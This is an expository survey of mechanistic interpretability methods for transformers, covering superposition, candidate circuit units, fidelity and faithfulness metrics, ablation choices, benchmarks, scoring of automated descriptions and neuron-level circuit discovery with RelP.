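# Getting interpretable units out of dense transformers: sparse dictionaries, weight decomposition and modular architectures

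## What a dense transformer is made of and why its parts are hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, by examining its weights and internal values. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In language models, researchers usually look for a circuit, which is a small set of internal parts and the connections between them that together account for one behaviour, such as choosing the pronoun that fits a name.

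An explanation of that kind needs parts. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has large matrices of numbers adjusted by training, rather than variables and functions that somebody chose and named. In an ordinary or "dense" transformer, nearly all of those numbers are nonzero, and most units take part in every computation. Researchers disagree about whether such a model already contains parts worth naming and, if it doesn't, how best to obtain them.

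### From tokens to neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case.

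The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of blocks, twelve in GPT-2 Small. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, so they treat it as a communication channel between layers. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

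Every block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head computes a weight for each earlier position, takes the weighted average of the streams at those positions, and adds a linear function of that average to the current position's stream. Heads are often only 64 or 128 dimensions wide. Elhage and colleagues show that a layer's heads can be treated as independent, with outputs that add up, and that this is mathematically equivalent to the usual textbook description of them as one stacked computation.

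The MLP layer, or MLP block, works on one position at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step that comes before it, and a constant term at the end, it computes

a = σ(Wᵢₙ x + b)

x′ = x + Wₒᵤₜ a

Here x is the residual stream going in and x′ is the stream coming out. Wᵢₙ maps x to a vector that is typically four times as long (3,072 entries in GPT-2 Small), and b is a list of constants. σ is a nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately. The simplest is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many newer models use a gated version, in which each entry of the vector a is the product of two linear functions of x, one of which has gone through the nonlinearity.

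Each entry of *a* is a neuron. Its row of Wᵢₙ determines which direction in the stream activates it, and its column of Wₒᵤₜ is the one fixed vector it can add to the stream, scaled by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The block's output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

Since layers communicate by addition, the direct linear effect of one neuron on a later one is also easy to compute. This effect, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input row. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons and more than 600 million pairs of them in different layers. Almost none of those virtual weights is exactly zero, and many may be just interference.

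### Which axes mean anything

A basis is a set of directions along which to measure a vector. The same position can be given as kilometres east and north or, with different numbers, as kilometres along a road and away from it. The numbers in a model's memory are coordinates in one basis, and it is worth asking whether that basis is special before trying to interpret a coordinate.

The architecture gives no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by any rotation R of the 768-dimensional space, and replace every matrix W that reads from it with W Rᵀ. The stream is now Rx instead of x, but each layer still receives (W Rᵀ)(R x) = W x. The model therefore gives the same outputs, even though the coordinates of its stream have changed.

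The same rotation trick fails inside the MLP block because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which the ReLU acts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a basis privileged. In a privileged basis, it makes sense to ask whether a neuron means something because its direction isn't arbitrary, though the neuron may still have no single clear meaning.

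In large trained transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. Rotating a version of the model whose rescaling step is unaffected by rotation barely changed its prediction error, and models trained with random rotations built in learned about as well as the ordinary one. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts step sizes separately for each coordinate. The outliers seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need, and they are a poor guide to what it represents.

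### Polysemanticity and the superposition hypothesis

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in German or a bracket being open. The definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three versions without committing to any. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

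The superposition hypothesis is the leading explanation. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this can work. Assign them unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A model can store a set of active features by adding up their vectors. It can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

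| Features active, each at 1 | Stored vector | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the overlap produces only negative readouts, which the ReLU removes, so recovery is perfect. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, their vectors cancel and none is recovered.

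Someone inspecting the stored vector one coordinate at a time would see the horizontal coordinate move by 1 for feature 1 and by −0.5 for each of the other two features. The vertical coordinate moves by 0.87 for feature 2 and by −0.87 for feature 3. Both coordinates are polysemantic, and no rotation of the axes will fix that, because there are three feature directions and only two axes.

How well the triangle arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features an axis each, drop the third, and always guess its average, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. Below that, the triangle's error is smaller, by a factor of about 65 at p =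 0.01. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on sparsity, the assumption that most features are absent from most inputs.

A space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly orthogonal directions. Any two of the triangle's vectors have a dot product of 0.5 in absolute value, whereas for two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions it is typically about 0.04.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise from training alone. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when the features were dense, but stored more features than it had dimensions when they were sparse, using directions that were not all perpendicular. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best solution is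 the triangle above.

In a further experiment, a network with 40 ReLU neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, which takes two neurons per input if each neuron serves only one input. Each neuron handled a single input when the data was dense, but when the data was sparse enough, neurons handled several at once and the network still computed useful approximations. So superposition can occur in the privileged neuron basis as well as in a stream with no preferred axes, and a network can use it to compute features as well as store them.

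Polysemanticity alone does not establish superposition, which requires more feature directions than axes. Two features stored at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the two axes, make both coordinates polysemantic even though there are only as many features as axes. This is one of three such cases in the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, and a change of axes would fix it.

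Superposition therefore remains a hypothesis about trained language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Its case for extending the idea to them is that real neurons, like the toy ones, often seem to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones, and that language models know about a very large number of rare things. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) takes the mainstream view that recent evidence favours the hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) objects that most studies use sparse, uncorrelated features, as the calculation above does. Real features often occur together, and a pair that always did so would always have its readings halved in the triangle.

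*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, challenges superposition more directly. Cammarata helped find the original example of superposition, a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons, but now considers it a misreading because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer from almost zero to 99–100 percent. In place of superposition, the essay proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows from one meaning into neighbouring ones that look unrelated only to someone who has not followed the growth.

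That is good evidence against one famous case in a vision model, but Cammarata presents the wider claim as a working hypothesis. It is also more relevant to neurons than to the residual stream. If even a few thousand of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons add vectors with distinct meanings to the stream, those vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so they would overlap there even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

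### What a circuit asks of its units

A unit is any part of a model that a researcher can score, switch off and describe on its own. To be useful in a circuit, a set of units should meet five demands:

- Each unit can be addressed singly. Replacing its activation with zero or with its average, which researchers call ablation, should change that unit's contribution and leave the other units at the same step alone.
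- Few units matter on any one input. A list of ten thousand is a record of the computation, and nobody can follow it.
- Each unit has few connections, so that a diagram of the circuit has few lines as well as few boxes.
- A person can describe what the unit does, precisely enough to predict when it will be active.
- Together the units reproduce the original model. Otherwise the circuit explains some other network.

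These demands conflict, and a method can easily satisfy one by giving up the rest. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore count both the units and the connections that a circuit needs, and compare methods only where the substituted parts match the original model about equally well. They argue that pretrained transformers do not expose suitable units, which is at least partly true of the obvious candidates.

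If the units are whole layers, they reproduce the model exactly and are easy to switch off. But GPT-2 Small has only 24 layers (12 attention and 12 MLP), and all of them run on every token. Each MLP layer has 4.7 million weights and processes every kind of text the model can handle, so no short description could fit it.

Attention heads are finer units. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them, and some have clear functions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues identified "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. But a head has 64 dimensions, so it can carry many features at once. It also has no obvious smaller parts, because its axes are arbitrary. Rotating the value vectors it averages and undoing the rotation in its output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. Analyzing heads also leaves out the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the weights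 in each GPT-2 Small block.

Single coordinates of the residual stream have no useful description, because a rotated copy of the model would compute the same function with entirely different coordinates. Their connections are also hard to interpret, because every head and neuron reads from nearly all of them. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream has about 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and as many again after it, all communicating through the stream.

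Neurons come closest to being interpretable units. They are separately addressable, their axes are privileged, and keeping all of them keeps the model intact. But they are densely connected, with 768 input weights and 768 output weights per neuron in GPT-2 Small. Researchers dispute whether only a few neurons matter at a time and whether people can describe them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) report better results than the neuron's reputation would suggest.

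Someone with a trained model can therefore start with its neurons. If those are too hard to interpret, a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, supplies a larger set of directions, few of which are active at once. A transcoder does something similar but replaces a whole MLP layer. Other methods split the weight matrices, either into components learned by further training or into products of sparse matrices. The last resort is to train a different model, with mostly zero weights or with modules that switch on only when needed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks quite easily during training, but this increased the error. Decomposing a finished model leaves its performance unchanged, but there is no known set of correct features to check the results against.

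## Testing a set of units: fidelity, circuits and descriptions

Unlike neurons, autoencoders, transcoders and factored weights only approximate the original model, so the first thing to measure is how closely they reproduce it.

### Replacement fidelity

The usual measure of fidelity is the rise in cross-entropy (CE) loss when the new parts replace the old ones. CE is the average of −ln p over held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.01 means that the geometric mean of p falls by about 1 percent.

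CE can miss large changes, because it depends only on the right token and averages over positions. Suppose there are just two possible tokens. The original model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.2 at the next, and the replacement does the reverse. Both have a CE of 0.92, so the rise is zero. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions at each position:

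KL = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p is the original model's distribution, q is the replacement's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. KL is zero only where the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is 0.83 at both positions.

Neither number measures how much ability a given loss represents. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore also report pretraining compute recovered, the percentage of the original model's training compute that it took to reach the replacement's CE. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model with a CE of 2.71 into small pieces. With every piece active, the CE was 2.72, or 82.4 percent of the compute. Randomly weakening the pieces that an input did not seem to need raised the CE to 2.84, or 26.9 percent. Keeping only the pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 gave 3.02, or 8 percent.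 Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small rise in CE can mean a large drop in compute recovered. Few papers report this measure, and comparing it across models assumes that they were trained about equally efficiently.

Yan and colleagues score each circuit against its own replacement, so they compare circuits only between replacements whose CE differs by at most 0.001. Suppose the original model's margin for the right answer is 3, a good replacement's is also 3, and a poor one's is only 1. A circuit with a margin of 1 would then get a perfect score in the poor replacement and a third of that in the good one. Replacements with matching CE on general text can still have different margins on the task, so each replacement's task margin is worth reporting as well.

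### Scoring and ranking the units

To look for a circuit, researchers choose a task and a metric for performance on it. A standard task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The metric is usually the answer margin, the logit (score before conversion to a probability) of the right answer, "Anna", minus that of the wrong answer, "Tom".

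The direct way to score a unit is to change its activation, rerun the model and see how the margin moves. With tens of thousands of units, that takes tens of thousands of runs. First-order attribution estimates all the effects together:

score = (z(x) − z(x′)) × ∂m/∂z

Here z(x) is the unit's activation on the prompt x, and z(x′) is its activation on a counterfactual prompt x′, such as one with different names. The last factor is the slope of the margin m with respect to the activation. A single backward pass, as used in training, gives this slope for every unit. If there is no natural counterfactual, researchers set z(x′) to zero. They average the scores over training examples, rank the units, and take the top k for a range of k.

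The estimate is exact only if the margin changes linearly with the unit's activation. Suppose a later step caps the unit's effect, so that an activation of z contributes min(z, 1) to the margin, and z goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points along the way. Five evenly spaced points give 0.6, and ten give 0.9. Arora and colleagues used ten points, but got better results from RelP, a variant that needs only one backward pass.

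The ranking also depends on how negative scores are treated. Yan and colleagues set negative contributions to zero on each example before averaging, so a unit that always works against the right answer ends up at the bottom. Ranking by absolute size could put the same unit at the top. The unit belongs in an account of everything the model computes on the task, but not in a list of what produces the right answer.

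### Sufficiency and necessity

Two interventions on held-out examples test the selected set S. One keeps S and ablates all other units, and the other ablates S and keeps the rest. Let m(M) be the average margin of the full model, m(S) the margin with only S kept, m(¬S) the margin with only S ablated, and m(∅) the margin with every unit ablated. Yan and colleagues define

sufficiency = m(S) / m(M)

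necessity drop = m(M) − m(¬S)

Arora and colleagues subtract the margin of the empty circuit:

faithfulness = [m(S) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(¬S) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Completeness and the necessity drop both measure the effect of removing the circuit, and they carry the same information, since the necessity drop equals (1 − completeness) × [m(M) − m(∅)]. Faithfulness and sufficiency both measure the effect of keeping only the circuit, but they differ when the fully ablated model's score, m(∅), is not zero. If m(M) is 3, m(∅) is 1 and m(S) is 2, sufficiency is 0.67 but faithfulness is 0.5.

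The older terms come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced IOI in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of attention heads. It defines faithfulness as the difference |m(M) − m(S)|. This difference was 0.46 for the circuit, against the full model's margin of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the margin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the same terms for still other quantities.

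| Source | Keeping only the circuit | Best value | Removing the circuit or parts of it | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Sufficiency (ratio) | 1 | Necessity drop | Large |
| Arora and colleagues | Faithfulness (ratio above baseline) | 1 | Completeness | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Faithfulness (difference) | 0 | Incompleteness, for each part removed | 0 |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Faithfulness (KL); sufficiency (accuracy) | 0; high | Necessity (accuracy that remains) | 0 |

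An average score can hide a poor fit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit prompt by prompt. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the full model's margin, which can happen when that margin is close to zero. Averaging the percentages therefore gave a much higher score than dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so results should include the spread across prompts.

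### Zero, mean or resampled ablation

All these scores depend on what replaces an ablated activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but if a unit is never at zero in normal use, zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Zeroing also removes the part of the unit's contribution that is the same on every input.

Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its mean over a reference set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies. But the mean may be an unusual value. A unit that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half has a mean of 5, which it never takes. Resample ablation, also known as interchange ablation or activation patching, uses the unit's activation on another prompt. Each value is then one that the unit actually takes, but the combination of values across units may never occur, and the result depends on which other prompt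 is chosen.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Similarly, a zero-ablation circuit for IOI has to include the components that predict that a name comes next, while a mean-ablation circuit can omit them because the mean over similar sentences preserves that information.

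The choice of ablation method can change a circuit's score substantially. The 87 percent for the IOI circuit came from mean-ablating heads at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, resampled instead of averaging, or ablated at every position, some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits for completing Python documentation strings under resample ablation. Under mean ablation, one such circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but one of the same size in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00.

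Repeating a test on the same selected units with a second kind of ablation is therefore worthwhile. Yan and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small, replacing mean ablation with zero ablation, and their ranking of methods by circuit size did not change.

### How a wrong circuit can pass

Suppose three units, A, B and C, contribute +3, +4 and −4, which add up to an answer margin of 3. Ablating a unit removes its contribution. Keeping only A gives a margin of 3, so sufficiency is 1. Removing only A leaves 4 − 4 = 0, so completeness is 0. A search for the smallest set that reproduces the margin would return only A, which scores perfectly on both tests. But removing only B from the full model gives −1, which is the wrong answer, and removing only C gives 7.

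The tests miss B and C because they always ablate or keep the two together. The remedy is to keep A and toss a coin for each of the omitted units:

| Omitted units kept | Margin | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 7 | +4 |
| C only | −1 | −4 |
| Both | 3 | 0 |

Half of the draws are wrong by 4, so ten draws would miss the problem about one time in a thousand. The average margin is still exactly 3, so the check has to use the individual errors. The draws also show which units are responsible. The margin averages 5 when B is kept and 1 when it is not, a difference of +4. For C the averages are 1 and 5, a difference of −4.

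Such cancellation is a realistic worry, since Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 Small suppress the correct name on IOI while others promote it. A replication of work on weight-sparse transformers also obtained small, readable circuits that did not match what the model was doing. To guard against this, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to be preserved under every combination of ablations outside the selected set, which would count both B and C as important. They test random combinations and also search for the most damaging ones.

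Redundancy calls for a different check. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads copied it instead. Their completeness test removes the same part of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, and the circuit passes if the two margins still agree. The test exposes missing backups, but the one-unit circuit above would pass, because both margins are 3 with nothing removed and 0 with A removed.

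Random sampling can also miss large disagreements. Removing randomly chosen parts of the IOI circuit produced only small disagreements, but a greedy search found parts whose removal made the two margins differ by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin.

### Counting the cost

Any circuit can improve its scores by growing, so researchers plot them against size, in units or in connections. For connections, Yan and colleagues count active edges, the nonzero weights through which the selected units read and write:

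edge cost = Σ (‖rᵢ‖₀ + ‖wᵢ‖₀)

Here rᵢ and wᵢ are the read and write vectors of unit i, and ‖·‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. The two counts can rank circuits differently. Ten neurons in GPT-2 Small, each with 768 weights in and 768 out, have 15,360 edges, while a hundred units, each with 30 nonzero weights in and 30 out, have 6,000.

A circuit's size also needs a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit beats all 100, but this is an easy test to pass. *Circuit Condensation*, which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, also checks for unnecessary edges. Cutting the circuit's edges reduced median IOI accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting equally many random edges, but only 15 percent of the circuit's edges mattered individually. Seven circuits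 were small enough to test every subset, and five of them contained a smaller subset that worked as well.

### What the benchmarks standardise

Researchers can test a method in so many ways that a new one can easily look better than an old one just because its developers tested it differently. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardizes most of these choices. Its circuit track has four tasks (IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual for resample ablation, and a private test set guards against tuning to the answers.

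The benchmark doesn't score a single circuit. It takes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's edges, and calculates the faithfulness f of each as a ratio above the empty-circuit baseline. An edge here is a connection between components such as heads or MLP layers, so the counts are not comparable with Yan and colleagues' counts of weights. Selecting a component counts as selecting all its outgoing edges, and selecting part of it counts as the same fraction of them. There are two summary scores, where k is the fraction of edges kept:

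CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the full model, so lower is better. In the three-unit example, keeping A and B gives f = 7/3, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

Attribution with integrated gradients did best overall. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its two versions had a CMD of 0.01 and 0.02, against 0.72 for random circuits. Patching each edge exactly did much worse, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples. They also note that it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Circuits found with resample ablation beat those found with mean ablation, as expected, since the benchmark itself tests by resampling.

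*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same two scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD gives worse scores to methods that correctly find components with negative effects. In the three-unit example, ranking by absolute size selects B and C first because they are the two largest contributors, but together they give f = 0.

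The benchmark doesn't ablate random subsets of the omitted components, so it can miss pairs whose effects cancel. It also doesn't test whether anyone can describe the selected components. Researchers know the true circuit in only one small model, which Mueller and colleagues trained for the purpose. On that model, the best method scored 0.81 at telling true edges from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

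A good score on one set of prompts also does not carry over to others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used variants of IOI to test circuits containing 5 percent of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on them.

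Whether two circuits look alike can also depend on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in simple proofs. The dense and sparse models' circuits shared many of their top ten attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads. This overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random, and the overlap between groups of connections was low throughout. A claim that two models share a circuit should therefore state which parts were compared and how ties were broken.

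### Scoring written descriptions

A circuit made of numbered units isn't yet an explanation. In automated interpretability, one language model reads passages on which a unit is strongly active and writes a description of it. A second model, the scorer, then uses the description to make predictions about other passages. There are several ways to score them:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.
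- In detection, it judges whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones on which the unit is active.
- In purity scoring, it labels passages by how well they fit the description. The score is high if the unit's strongest activations fall on the passages that fit.

These scores agree only partly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), detection and simulation scores had a correlation of about 0.45, and one feature scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scores also concern only the inputs that activate a unit, so a good description may not explain how the unit affects the output.

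Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that writes them. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten best units on one draw of examples often overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance. Detection was the most reliable score, while fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no description and instead asks a judge to spot the odd one out among example passages. This tests whether a unit's examples belong together, but it doesn't supply a label for the circuit diagram.

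Some scores can be reached without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such units. The software that built the tests tended to mark more tokens in the inactive examples than in the active ones. A rule that only counted marks, given the number used for inactive examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for chance.

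Chen recommends reporting every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. Cutting passages at random points removed the clue of where the strongest activation falls. On these passages, simulation with one scorer gave an average correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The descriptions carried information about the units, though much less than the stored fuzzing scores suggest.

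## Using the model's own neurons

A model's neurons are the easiest units to try because they need no additional training. Researchers disagree about whether neurons give small circuits that people can describe.

Two results from 2023 convinced much of the field that individual neurons don't make interpretable units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues rated neurons from a small one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now reports very different results with better tools and newer models.

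Other early evidence was more mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, also from 2023, looked for more than 100 features in seven language models, using classifiers that each used only a few neurons. Early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons, but middle layers had neurons that each seemed to represent a single contextual feature. Neurons may therefore be usable as interpretable units in some layers but not in others.

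### Neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder latents mistakenly represented the neurons by the MLP block's output, which comes after multiplication by the down-projection Wₒᵤₜ. That output is in the residual stream's coordinates, and each neuron writes to nearly all of them. Even if only one neuron in a layer mattered, a circuit made of output coordinates might need thousands of them to pass on its effect.

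Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and a standard benchmark on subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some of the benchmark's four sentence templates put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested the top k on 40 held-out pairs with mean ablation. They counted a unit separately at each token position.

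With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder latents. RelP, a better ranking method, closed that gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

These circuits explain less than one might infer from their scores. Under mean ablation, the 200 neurons only have to distinguish singular from plural. They don't explain how the model predicts that a verb should come next.

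### How RelP ranks neurons

RelP is a form of first-order attribution that calculates the slope differently. It runs the model forward as usual, but in the backward pass it holds constant the divisor in the normalization step, the attention weights, and the sigmoid inside the SiLU nonlinearity (SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z)).

The normalization step shows why this helps. Suppose, as a simplification, that it divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and that a later unit uses only the first number. If we multiply each input by the ordinary slope of the output with respect to that input, the first input gets a score of 0.384 and the second gets −0.384. These add up to zero because doubling both inputs wouldn't change the output. If we instead hold the length fixed at 5, the first input gets 0.6 and the second gets 0, which add up to the full output of 0.6.

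SiLU causes a similar problem. Its curve reaches a minimum of about −0.28 at z = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so the ordinary estimate attributes none of the output to the input. Treating the sigmoid as a constant, fixed at its value of 0.22, attributes the full output to the input, since −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

Gated MLPs also multiply pairs of activations, and ordinary slopes count each product twice. For 3 × 2 = 6, each factor times its slope is 6, so the scores total 12. RelP's half rule halves both scores so that they add up to 6. Together, these rules keep the total score constant from one layer to the next, whereas ordinary slopes can be noisy in deep models. RelP did best of the attribution methods that Arora and colleagues ran on the MIB benchmark.

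RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it can't measure a neuron's effect on which positions later heads attend to. A neuron whose only role was to redirect attention would score zero, even if ablating it changed the answer. But this can only distort the ranking, since the final tests of each circuit use the unmodified model.

Researchers often have no matched pairs of prompts for the behaviour they want to study, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the original sentences, measuring each activation from zero instead of from its value on a second prompt. Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

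Connections were much less sparse. RelP scores the connection between two neurons by multiplying the later neuron's score by the share of its activation that comes from the earlier one. If the earlier neuron supplies 2 of the later neuron's activation of 8, and the later neuron's score is 4, the connection scores 1. The best version counted only direct effects, not paths through neurons in between. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, it still needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram.

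### From Dallas to Austin

"What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had traced such steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which are trained replacements for MLP layers. Arora and colleagues tried to find the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a procedure that others can follow on their own prompts:

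1. Choose a quantity to explain. They used the sum of the model's five highest next-token logits.
2. Score every neuron with RelP, measuring from zero, and keep those that account for at least 0.5 percent of that quantity.
3. Look up a written description of each neuron. An existing set of automatic descriptions was available for this model.
4. Group the neurons whose descriptions suggest the same role.
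5. Multiply each group's activations by a constant and check whether the output changes in the way that the role predicts.

They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. For the Dallas question, they picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions from the 257 that passed the threshold. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the categories in the transcoder study. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of a different state. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer.

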